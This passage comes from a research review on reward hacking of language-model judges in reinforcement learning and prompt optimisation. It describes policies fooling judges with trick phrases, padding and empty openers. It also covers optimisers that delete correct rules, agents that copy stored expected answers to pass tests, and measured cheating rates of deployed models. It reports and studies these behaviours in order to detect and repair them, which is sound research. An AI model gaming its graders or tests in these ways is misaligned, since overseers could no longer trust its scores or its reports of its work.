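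Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. If training raises the first average to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

The responses written with the rubric in view are a good standard for comparison. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave them average scores between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. The policy's ordinary responses never scored above 0.38.

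In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). Two measures that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of each run, so a developer who watched only that score would not have known when to stop training.

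Stopping at the right time made little difference in these experiments. For the three sizes of policy trained against the weak judge in medicine, stopping when the training judge's score peaked, rather than at the best point, lowered the panel's score by less than 2%. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so the timing could differ in a repeat. The gap measures progress towards the rubric's criteria, so it can't show whether those criteria are wrong.

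### When the rubric leaves something out

The medical policy trained against the strong judge shows this second problem. The three panel models compared its responses with the original model's on 500 questions. They picked the trained policy's response on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but picked the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them.

Because the same models made both comparisons, a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. Without the rubrics, they also rated five qualities and the response as a whole from 1 to 7:

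| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of checks for errors or unwanted content that they passed fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

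A longer response has more chances both to include something the rubric rewards and to be wrong. Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, though the proportion of claims that were incorrect was not higher. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with different weights to see whether its responses would stay shorter and more accurate.

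The imbalance is easy to create by accident, because whoever writes a rubric can list the facts a summary should contain but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

HealthBench has the same weakness to a lesser degree, with 76.1% of its weight on inclusion. The trained policy scored much higher than the original model on the HealthBench rubrics, but when the panel models judged the responses without the rubrics, they rated the trained policy slightly lower overall, at 4.41 against 4.64. The HealthBench gains in the earlier comparison of weak and strong judges may therefore overstate the improvement in both policies.

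Quality still fell less after training against the strong judge than against the weak one. In ratings made without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

The judges without rubrics were biased too, towards concise answers. Their prompt included conciseness and relevance as criteria, with an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. Recent judges also tend to penalise padding without being told to. Those instructions and that tendency may explain part of the preference for the original model, and no person compared the responses. But scoring a long, error-prone list below a shorter, accurate answer is reasonable in medicine, and the rubrics largely left this out.

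The references in every part of this study are also models. To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The members had macro F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81, and the strong training judge scored 0.80 in both subjects. Judged by the experts' labels, the panel members were hardly better than the strong judge they were checking. An expert might therefore have allowed some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that counted as wrong in medicine. The contrast between weak and strong judges is better supported, because the weak judge scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

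That comparison with experts used responses from older models that nobody had trained against these judges. A panel that matches experts on such responses can still share a blind spot with the training judge, and a policy could exploit that blind spot without raising the measured rate.

### Optimising a prompt instead of a model

This can also happen without changing a model's weights. A prompt optimiser uses one language model to rewrite another's instructions, tests each version on a set of cases, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If a judge supplies the score, the optimiser can find the judge's mistakes the same way training does.

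*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such programs, mostly to review contracts and other legal documents. In one case, the system had to identify a faulty clause and explain the fault, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying faults did not improve.

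In another case, a data-processing error had reversed some of the correct answers, so that a contract without required tax clauses counted as compliant. The system flagged the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the faulty answer and marked the system wrong. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, so every later review lacked them. In an ordinary test, a single wrong label would only have lowered the score by a few points.

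An optimiser can select a judge prompt that produces no usable scores. In an early version of a program for improving a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read any scores in the judge's output, so it gave everything a default of 3 out of 5. The original judge had been too generous, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the placeholder as the best version. A person who audited the result found the mistake.

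A developer who tunes a judge can also over-optimise it against the labels. Wahi adjusted the code judge until it gave exactly the same score as human engineers on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, it matched the labels on only 51.9%. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Fitting the prompt too closely to a small sample is a likely cause. Some of the drop may also reflect a difference in how the directories were labelled, because people labelled only the 15 and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39.

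Optimising against a judge did not always go wrong. On the largest set of contracts, a round of prompt editing raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the optimiser could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 it could not, so the edits evidently did more than fit particular cases. However, the same judge graded both groups, so a phrase that earned undeserved passes regardless of the contract would also have raised both rates.

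These are one engineer's reports on small test sets, and the figures come from single runs. They are good evidence that each failure can happen, but not of how often it happens.

In his paper comparing the three approaches, Wahi notes that prompts have one advantage over weights: a person can read what has changed. The preamble full of favoured terms would be obvious to anyone who opened the prompt. The effects of an edit are harder to foresee. Best-of-n selection can move a model's outputs only a limited distance from where they started. By KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the limit is

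log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 4.5 for n = 256. A limit on a prompt's length sets no such bound, since one added line can change every response.

Limiting how far a system can move from the original model does not guarantee safety either. In the example at the start of this section, 1% of the original model's summaries already contained the phrase that fooled the judge, so selecting those summaries was enough to exploit it. This may also be why penalising drift from the original model did not prevent reward hacking in the experiments with non-reasoning judges.

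Some exploits bypass the judge's reading of the output. In Wahi's early tests, agents (models that can use tools such as a file system) found stored results from previous runs and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set, while the same system passed 68.1% without access to the files. One case exposed the copying because its expected answer was, by accident, one that no honest analysis would produce.

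### How often finished models exploit a scorer

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often different models take such shortcuts. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

The rates in late 2026 varied widely between models. All except Gemini 4 Neon's come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

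| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The two Gemini models behaved differently even though they come from the same company, so a developer can't assume that one of its models will behave like another.

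Gray Swan's summary of the test does not state whether a language model, a program or a person decides that an agent has cheated, or whether the agents were exploiting language-model judges or some other kind of scorer. The figures are therefore evidence of how often these models cheat on such tasks, not of how easily a judge can be fooled. They also describe finished models, and a model that rarely cheats in these scenarios could still learn to exploit a judge's mistakes if a developer trained it further against that judge.

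## Finding the flaw and revising the criteria or the judge

A developer who trains a policy against a judge should expect the policy to find some flaw and plan for repairs. In each round of repairs, the developer predicts which flaw the policy is likely to exploit, watches for it during training, works out whether the criterion or the judge's verdict was wrong, revises the criterion or the judge accordingly, and tests again on new outputs with new human labels.

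### Predicting the exploit

Giving a judge a set of empty responses before training shows which ones it accepts. But a policy that never writes a phrase can't earn a reward for it, however gullible the judge is. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines both rates in a number called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

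A pattern's exposure is the estimated number of undeserved rewards it will earn per step at the start of training. Suppose each step uses 256 responses. The policy writes one phrase in 1.2% of them, and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.012 × 0.63 = 1.9. The policy writes a second phrase in 4% of responses, but the judge accepts it only 13% of the time, so its exposure is 1.3. The policy should learn to exploit the first phrase sooner, although it starts out writing the second more than three times as often.

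The researchers tested this on mathematics problems, with judges that saw the correct answer. They used 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses, far too few for training to reinforce. To make them more frequent, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They rotated these shares so that every pattern was common in one starting policy and rare in another. Then they measured both rates, recorded the exposures, and trained with GRPO against seven judges.

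The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by the rate at which the policy wrote it. The first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it was highest on neither rate.

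A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Because that share is high, the researchers ran six more tests with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of the two rates, taken alone, pointed to the other. Exposure pointed to the correct pattern in all six tests.

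Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. Exploitation began after a pattern had earned a few hundred rewards, so doubling the exposure about halved the time it took. The fitted curve puts the start near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 67 for an exposure of 4. But these predictions are imprecise. A typical one was step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and exploitation began earlier than the curve predicted in the tests with two patterns.

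All the exploitation took place on hard problems, which the original policy solved in only one or two of eight attempts. Early in training, a judge accepted about a fifth of the responses to these problems. An accepted trick was therefore often one of the few successes in its group, and GRPO gave it a large adjusted reward. On easy problems, where most honest attempts succeeded, the same trick received less than half as much. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. For patient summaries, these results suggest looking first at criteria that honest summaries rarely meet.

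The researchers also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a trick. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had never been using that pattern and exploited the same one as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

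Exposure identified the pattern in three of those four runs. It failed in the fourth because the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary responses (30% versus 26%).

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first, even though its exposure before training had been low. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average reward rises to the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. After that, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can spread. A developer who sees one exploit should therefore next check the patterns with the highest false-positive rates among those the policy still sometimes writes.

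These results come from one small policy, 300 training steps, problems with a single right answer, and patterns that the researchers knew about and had planted. A larger policy could find a pattern that nobody has listed. But the measurement is easy to make. To apply it to summaries, a developer could draw a few thousand from the starting policy, count how many call a drug safe without support, and have people check how often the judge accepts the unsupported claim.

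### Watching for it with planted biases

During training, a developer needs to notice when the policy begins to exploit something. It is hard to know whether a method of noticing works, because in an ordinary run nobody knows the true quality of the outputs or the step at which exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias of their own. One judge scores the response against its rubric. A second judge checks only whether the response has a chosen feature, and adds a bonus if it does:

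reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

They record the rubric score separately, so they can see when the reward rises but the rubric score does not. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the two scores have clearly diverged and the feature is common among the top-scoring responses.

They planted four preferences, one at a time: for particular words, for blessing phrases, for self-praise and for a fixed format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of preference and dataset. The policy did not discover the preference for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it hardly ever wrote them there.

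Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues relate this variation to an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio divides the odds that a good response has the feature by the odds that a poor one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

| Planted preference | Training tasks | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
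|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that accompanied good responses came early, perhaps because training for quality made them more frequent before the bonus mattered much. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, self-praise may have been rare at the start, which exposure would measure but the odds ratio doesn't.

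Self-praise was discovered late but was no less harmful. Training on the HealthBench rubrics without a planted bias raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1 instead. With the bonus for blessing phrases, the score rose only to 43.2, so that policy lost most of the benefit of training.

Wang and colleagues then used the six runs to test detectors that were given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric score. The best was a language-model agent that compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted that feature across the log and narrowed down when it began to rise sharply. It detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates were off from the reference onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because of an 82-step error on the format run, where the change was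 gradual. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. A summary containing self-praise may look harmless until it is compared with summaries from 300 steps earlier.

All six of these logs contained hacking, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The planted biases were also few and simple, and real ones can overlap. A developer can still use the idea by adding a bonus for some harmless feature, such as naming a particular colour, to a short training run and checking whether the people or programs monitoring the run notice. Other warning signs include the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap from the rubric experiments.

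### Does a stronger judge help, or only a wider lead?

How soon a policy starts exploiting its judge might depend on how good the judge is, or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. A developer who believes the gap matters would replace the judge whenever the policy improves. Wang (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in a separate study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by training two small Qwen2.5 policies against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The tasks were school mathematics problems, and this time the judges did not see the correct answers. An AI model ran the computations and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

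The judges accepted more and more answers in every combination where Wang logged acceptances, but the policies' accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 points. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with that reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

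In one example, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer, although it contained no trick phrase.

To measure how badly a judge was fooled, Wang divided the rise in its false-positive rate by the largest rise possible from its starting value. If the rate rises from 16% to 47%, this fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16) = 0.37. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The second column is the chance, before training, that the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

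| Judge | Chance of ranking correctly | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 19 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 39 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 192 (estimate) |

Better judges ended up being fooled less, and within each family the larger judge did better. Size alone was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

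To test the effect of the judge's lead over the policy, Wang picked two combinations in advance. In one, the 3B Qwen judge graded the smaller policy. In the other, the 7B judge graded the larger policy and had a smaller lead. If the lead determined how soon a judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, the policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the lead as the main cause when the judge is at least as strong as the policy, but with 12 combinations Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. An added combination with a judge smaller than the policy didn't separate them either, because that judge solved problems about as well as the policy and came from another model family.

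The two experiments involved different flaws, which is why these results seem to conflict with the finding that accuracy on ordinary answers was no guide. Wang's policies exploited the judge with kinds of wrong solutions they already wrote often, so an accuracy test on their outputs included many of them. Such a test would almost never include a lone "{". A developer should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on the policy's own outputs and, separately, on a list of known tricks.

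### Deciding which part failed

Suppose the judge's scores keep rising late in training, but readers like the summaries less. The developer takes 60 of the highest-scoring summaries and asks careful readers whether each one meets every criterion as written and whether they would want a patient to read it.

In 25 of the 60 summaries, the readers find a judging error: the summary fails a criterion that the judge passed. One says that patients "can take dulaglutide with confidence", and the judge didn't count this as a claim that the drug is safe. Another 14 summaries meet every criterion but are still poor, because they name the group, the placebo and the effect, then add nine unrequested paragraphs about diabetes. These failures come from the specification gap. The remaining 21 summaries are good.

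The developer should do the same with 60 high-scoring summaries from early in training. If the readers find 22 judging errors there too, the judge was already making them and training has added hardly any. If they find no overlong summaries there, the policy has learned to exploit the missing criterion. Adding that criterion is then more urgent than fixing the judging errors, even though its absence accounts for fewer of the bad summaries.

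Some of the repairs below touch neither the criteria nor the judge. They change how strongly training can exploit whatever flaws are there.

### Repairing the criteria

The fix for the overlong summaries is a new criterion, such as "Includes only information that helps the reader understand this study." It is hard to notice in time that such a criterion is needed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find missing criteria automatically during training. A language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy and turns important differences into new criteria. If only the current policy adds nine paragraphs of background, a comparison reveals this before training ends.

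*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concentrates instead on the best responses. It argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from a failure to tell excellent responses from merely good ones, and refines the rubric by comparing strong responses. This makes sense when a program keeps only the best of 64 summaries, because the order of the top few matters far more than the order of the bad ones, which won't win anyway. If two summaries of the dulaglutide trial both get full marks, and readers prefer the one that says how much blood sugar fell, then the rubric should include a criterion for stating the size of the effect.

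Both methods narrow the specification gap but rely on a language model to identify what the rubric lacks. That model may overlook the same things as the judge, or add its own bias toward headings or confident wording. Somebody still has to check whether the new criteria belong to the intent. The same judge then has to apply them, so if it misses implied claims, it will keep missing them under a longer rubric.

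A third option is to add the same negative criteria to every rubric, each describing a known fault. This would correct some of the imbalance in rubrics that put 90% of their weight on things to include, but it only works for faults that somebody has already seen.

### Repairing the judge, or adding more judges

To fix errors in judging, the developer can switch to a stronger judge or retrain the current one, as researchers did with empty openers and with sets of rules. Developers also commonly average the scores of several judges, so that a trick that fools one raises the average only a little.

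How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the first untouched. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

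independent judges. Five judges with uncorrelated errors are worth five. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, and no number of further judges with that correlation would bring the total above 2.

They also prove a limit on how far selection can inflate a score. When a program picks the best of K outputs, the average amount by which the panel overrates the winner is at most

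average offset + √(2 × v × ln K)

The offset is the amount the panel adds to the score of every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response wins. v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If v is 1 squared point for a single judge and K is 64, the second term is 2.9 points for one judge, 1.3 for five independent judges, and 2.2 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

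For the limit to hold, v must account for rare, large errors, and the ordinary variance may not do that. In the earlier example of best-of-n selection, the judge scored 99% of summaries exactly right and gave full marks to the other 1%, which were worthless. The variance of its error is about 0.01. Using that as v for 256 draws gives an overstatement of at most 0.34, but the actual overstatement was 0.92. Afrin and Shihab point out that a measured variance does not by itself establish v. A phrase that fools every judge but rarely appears hardly changes the variance, and a search will find it.

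A developer also can't find shared errors by looking at disagreement between judges. Suppose five judges all give a summary 4.5 out of 5. The scores would be the same whether the summary deserves 4.5 or deserves 3.5 and every judge scored it a point too high. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share, which averaging already reduces.

Detecting the errors that the judges share requires evidence from outside the panel, such as human labels. These labels also contain mistakes, and when the developer subtracts a mistaken label from the five judges' scores, all five appear to have made the same error. The developer can address this by using two outside sources whose mistakes are unrelated, such as a reader and a program that checks the numbers, and counting only errors that show up against both. Mathematically, this means taking the covariance between the errors measured against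 one source and those measured against the other. This works only if the sources' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely with two similar language models.

### Making flaws harder to exploit in training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three, without revising the criteria or the judge. Within a step, they score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stay comparable. They use the full rubric for evaluation.

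The idea is to make any single criterion an unreliable source of reward. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points because of one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria removed at random, both leads average 2 points. But the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight, so the broad improvement gives training a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and have not shown that it causes their results.

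They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to questions from two other benchmarks. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Overcredited" is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: overcredited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overcredited |
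|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The gain from dropout comes late in training. The medical runs all peaked at nearly the same score, between 30.9% and 31.5%. In science, the score without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. With half the criteria removed, it fell 16.4 points, about three quarters as much. A developer with good evidence of when to stop training would have gained much less from dropout.

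Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, and removing 50% did not help the smallest model in medicine. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite on the medical rubrics, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. The stronger judge's score was then 27.0%, lower than with no intervention, perhaps because this weighting puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

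Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria in a rubric require a clear structure in different words, removing half the criteria at random removes both only a quarter of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block removes both half the time, and it improved the scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Each setting was run only once, and the reference is another language model.

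Dropout has a drawback when a criterion guards against a serious fault. On any step that drops "Claims that the drug is safe", nothing penalises the claim, so a developer would probably want to exempt that criterion. Dropout also seems unlikely to stop a trick that scores well on every criterion, such as the invented policy that fooled one gold judge, because it would score well on any subset too.

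Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the training objective instead. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the reward fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. They subtract a penalty for steepness:

objective = expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

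where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that many exploits are narrow. A judge may give a wrong answer full marks with one odd arrangement of brackets and no marks without it, whereas the real quality of an answer rarely depends on such a detail. Steering away from steep places should therefore keep the policy where the reward is more accurate. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes it again. In one setting this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent writing the responses.

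They tested it on school mathematics with a small judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had access to the correct answers. The table gives the share of new problems that two policies solved.

| Reward | Restraint on training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge | Penalty for drifting from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
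| Judge | Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact check by a program | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Exact check by a program | Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Policies trained without any restraint learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and new formatting tags, and the larger one nearly lost the ability to solve problems. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage and worked clearly better than the usual penalty for drift. Even with the gradient penalty, the larger policy trained against the judge ended about 5 points below the one trained on exact checks without any restraint.

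The method depends on exploits being narrow. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could be wrong over a broad, flat region, and that the penalty might then push the policy towards it. They did not see this happen. But a judge that passes any fluent summary, even one that omits the placebo, seems to have this kind of error, because small changes in wording don't change its verdict. The wrong sum of 31 that Wang's judge accepted may be another example. For errors like these, a developer should trust repairs to the judge more than the penalty.

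### Testing again, and whether the gap ever closes

After a repair, the developer trains again and has people label outputs from the new policy, because the labels used to make the repair can't also be used to test it.

If people read 100 new summaries and find no trace of an exploit, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 256 responses per step, an exploit at that rate would have an exposure of up to 7.7 if the judge always accepts it. In the main mathematics runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. To show that an exploit's exposure is below that level, people would need to read about 400 summaries without finding it. The threshold would be different for another task, but reading a few dozen outputs is weak evidence that an exploit is absent. A program can search thousands of outputs for tricks it can recognize, such as a fixed phrase.

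Some evidence suggests that enough rounds of revision could close the gap between the score and the intent. Rewriting principles made early assistants less accusatory, retraining on cut-off responses made a judge reject most empty openers, and every repair with numbers in the tables above improved at least one independent measure. A rubric also only needs to be right about the texts that the policy writes, and new labels keep adding examples of those.

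But a repaired score is a new proxy, and a policy trained against it can find new flaws to exploit. When researchers blocked the exploited pattern in two mathematics runs, the policy began exploiting another after only 10 or 20 more steps. None of the studies of repairs followed a policy through many rounds of repair by people, so it is unknown whether the flaws become rarer with each round or just harder to see.

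Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, prove a more general limit. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected score while lowering the expected true reward. When policies can give any probabilities to their possible outputs, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which either the expected proxy score or the expected true reward is the same for every policy.

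This is a much stronger demand than ranking outputs correctly, as a small example shows. A model can write three summaries:

| Summary | True quality | Judge's score | Judge's score after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge ranks A, B and C in the right order. A policy that always writes B has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.5. Another policy writes C 60% of the time and A the other 40%, so its quality and score are both 0.6. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers the quality. This can happen because an expected score is an average, which depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Only a judge whose scores are a rescaled version of the true quality would rule this out.

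The theorem requires a continuous range of policies. With a finite set, there are always useful unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward. The theorem also shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it. In the example, a policy that trains long enough will probably learn to write C every time, which is best by both measures. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed true reward, but the work on criteria drift found that people revise what they want as they read new outputs.

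So refinement can't be expected to produce a score that is safe to maximise without limit, but it can reduce the possible losses. Before the repair in the example, a policy that always wrote B could lose almost 0.4 in quality while its score rose. After the repair, the loss can be at most 0.05.
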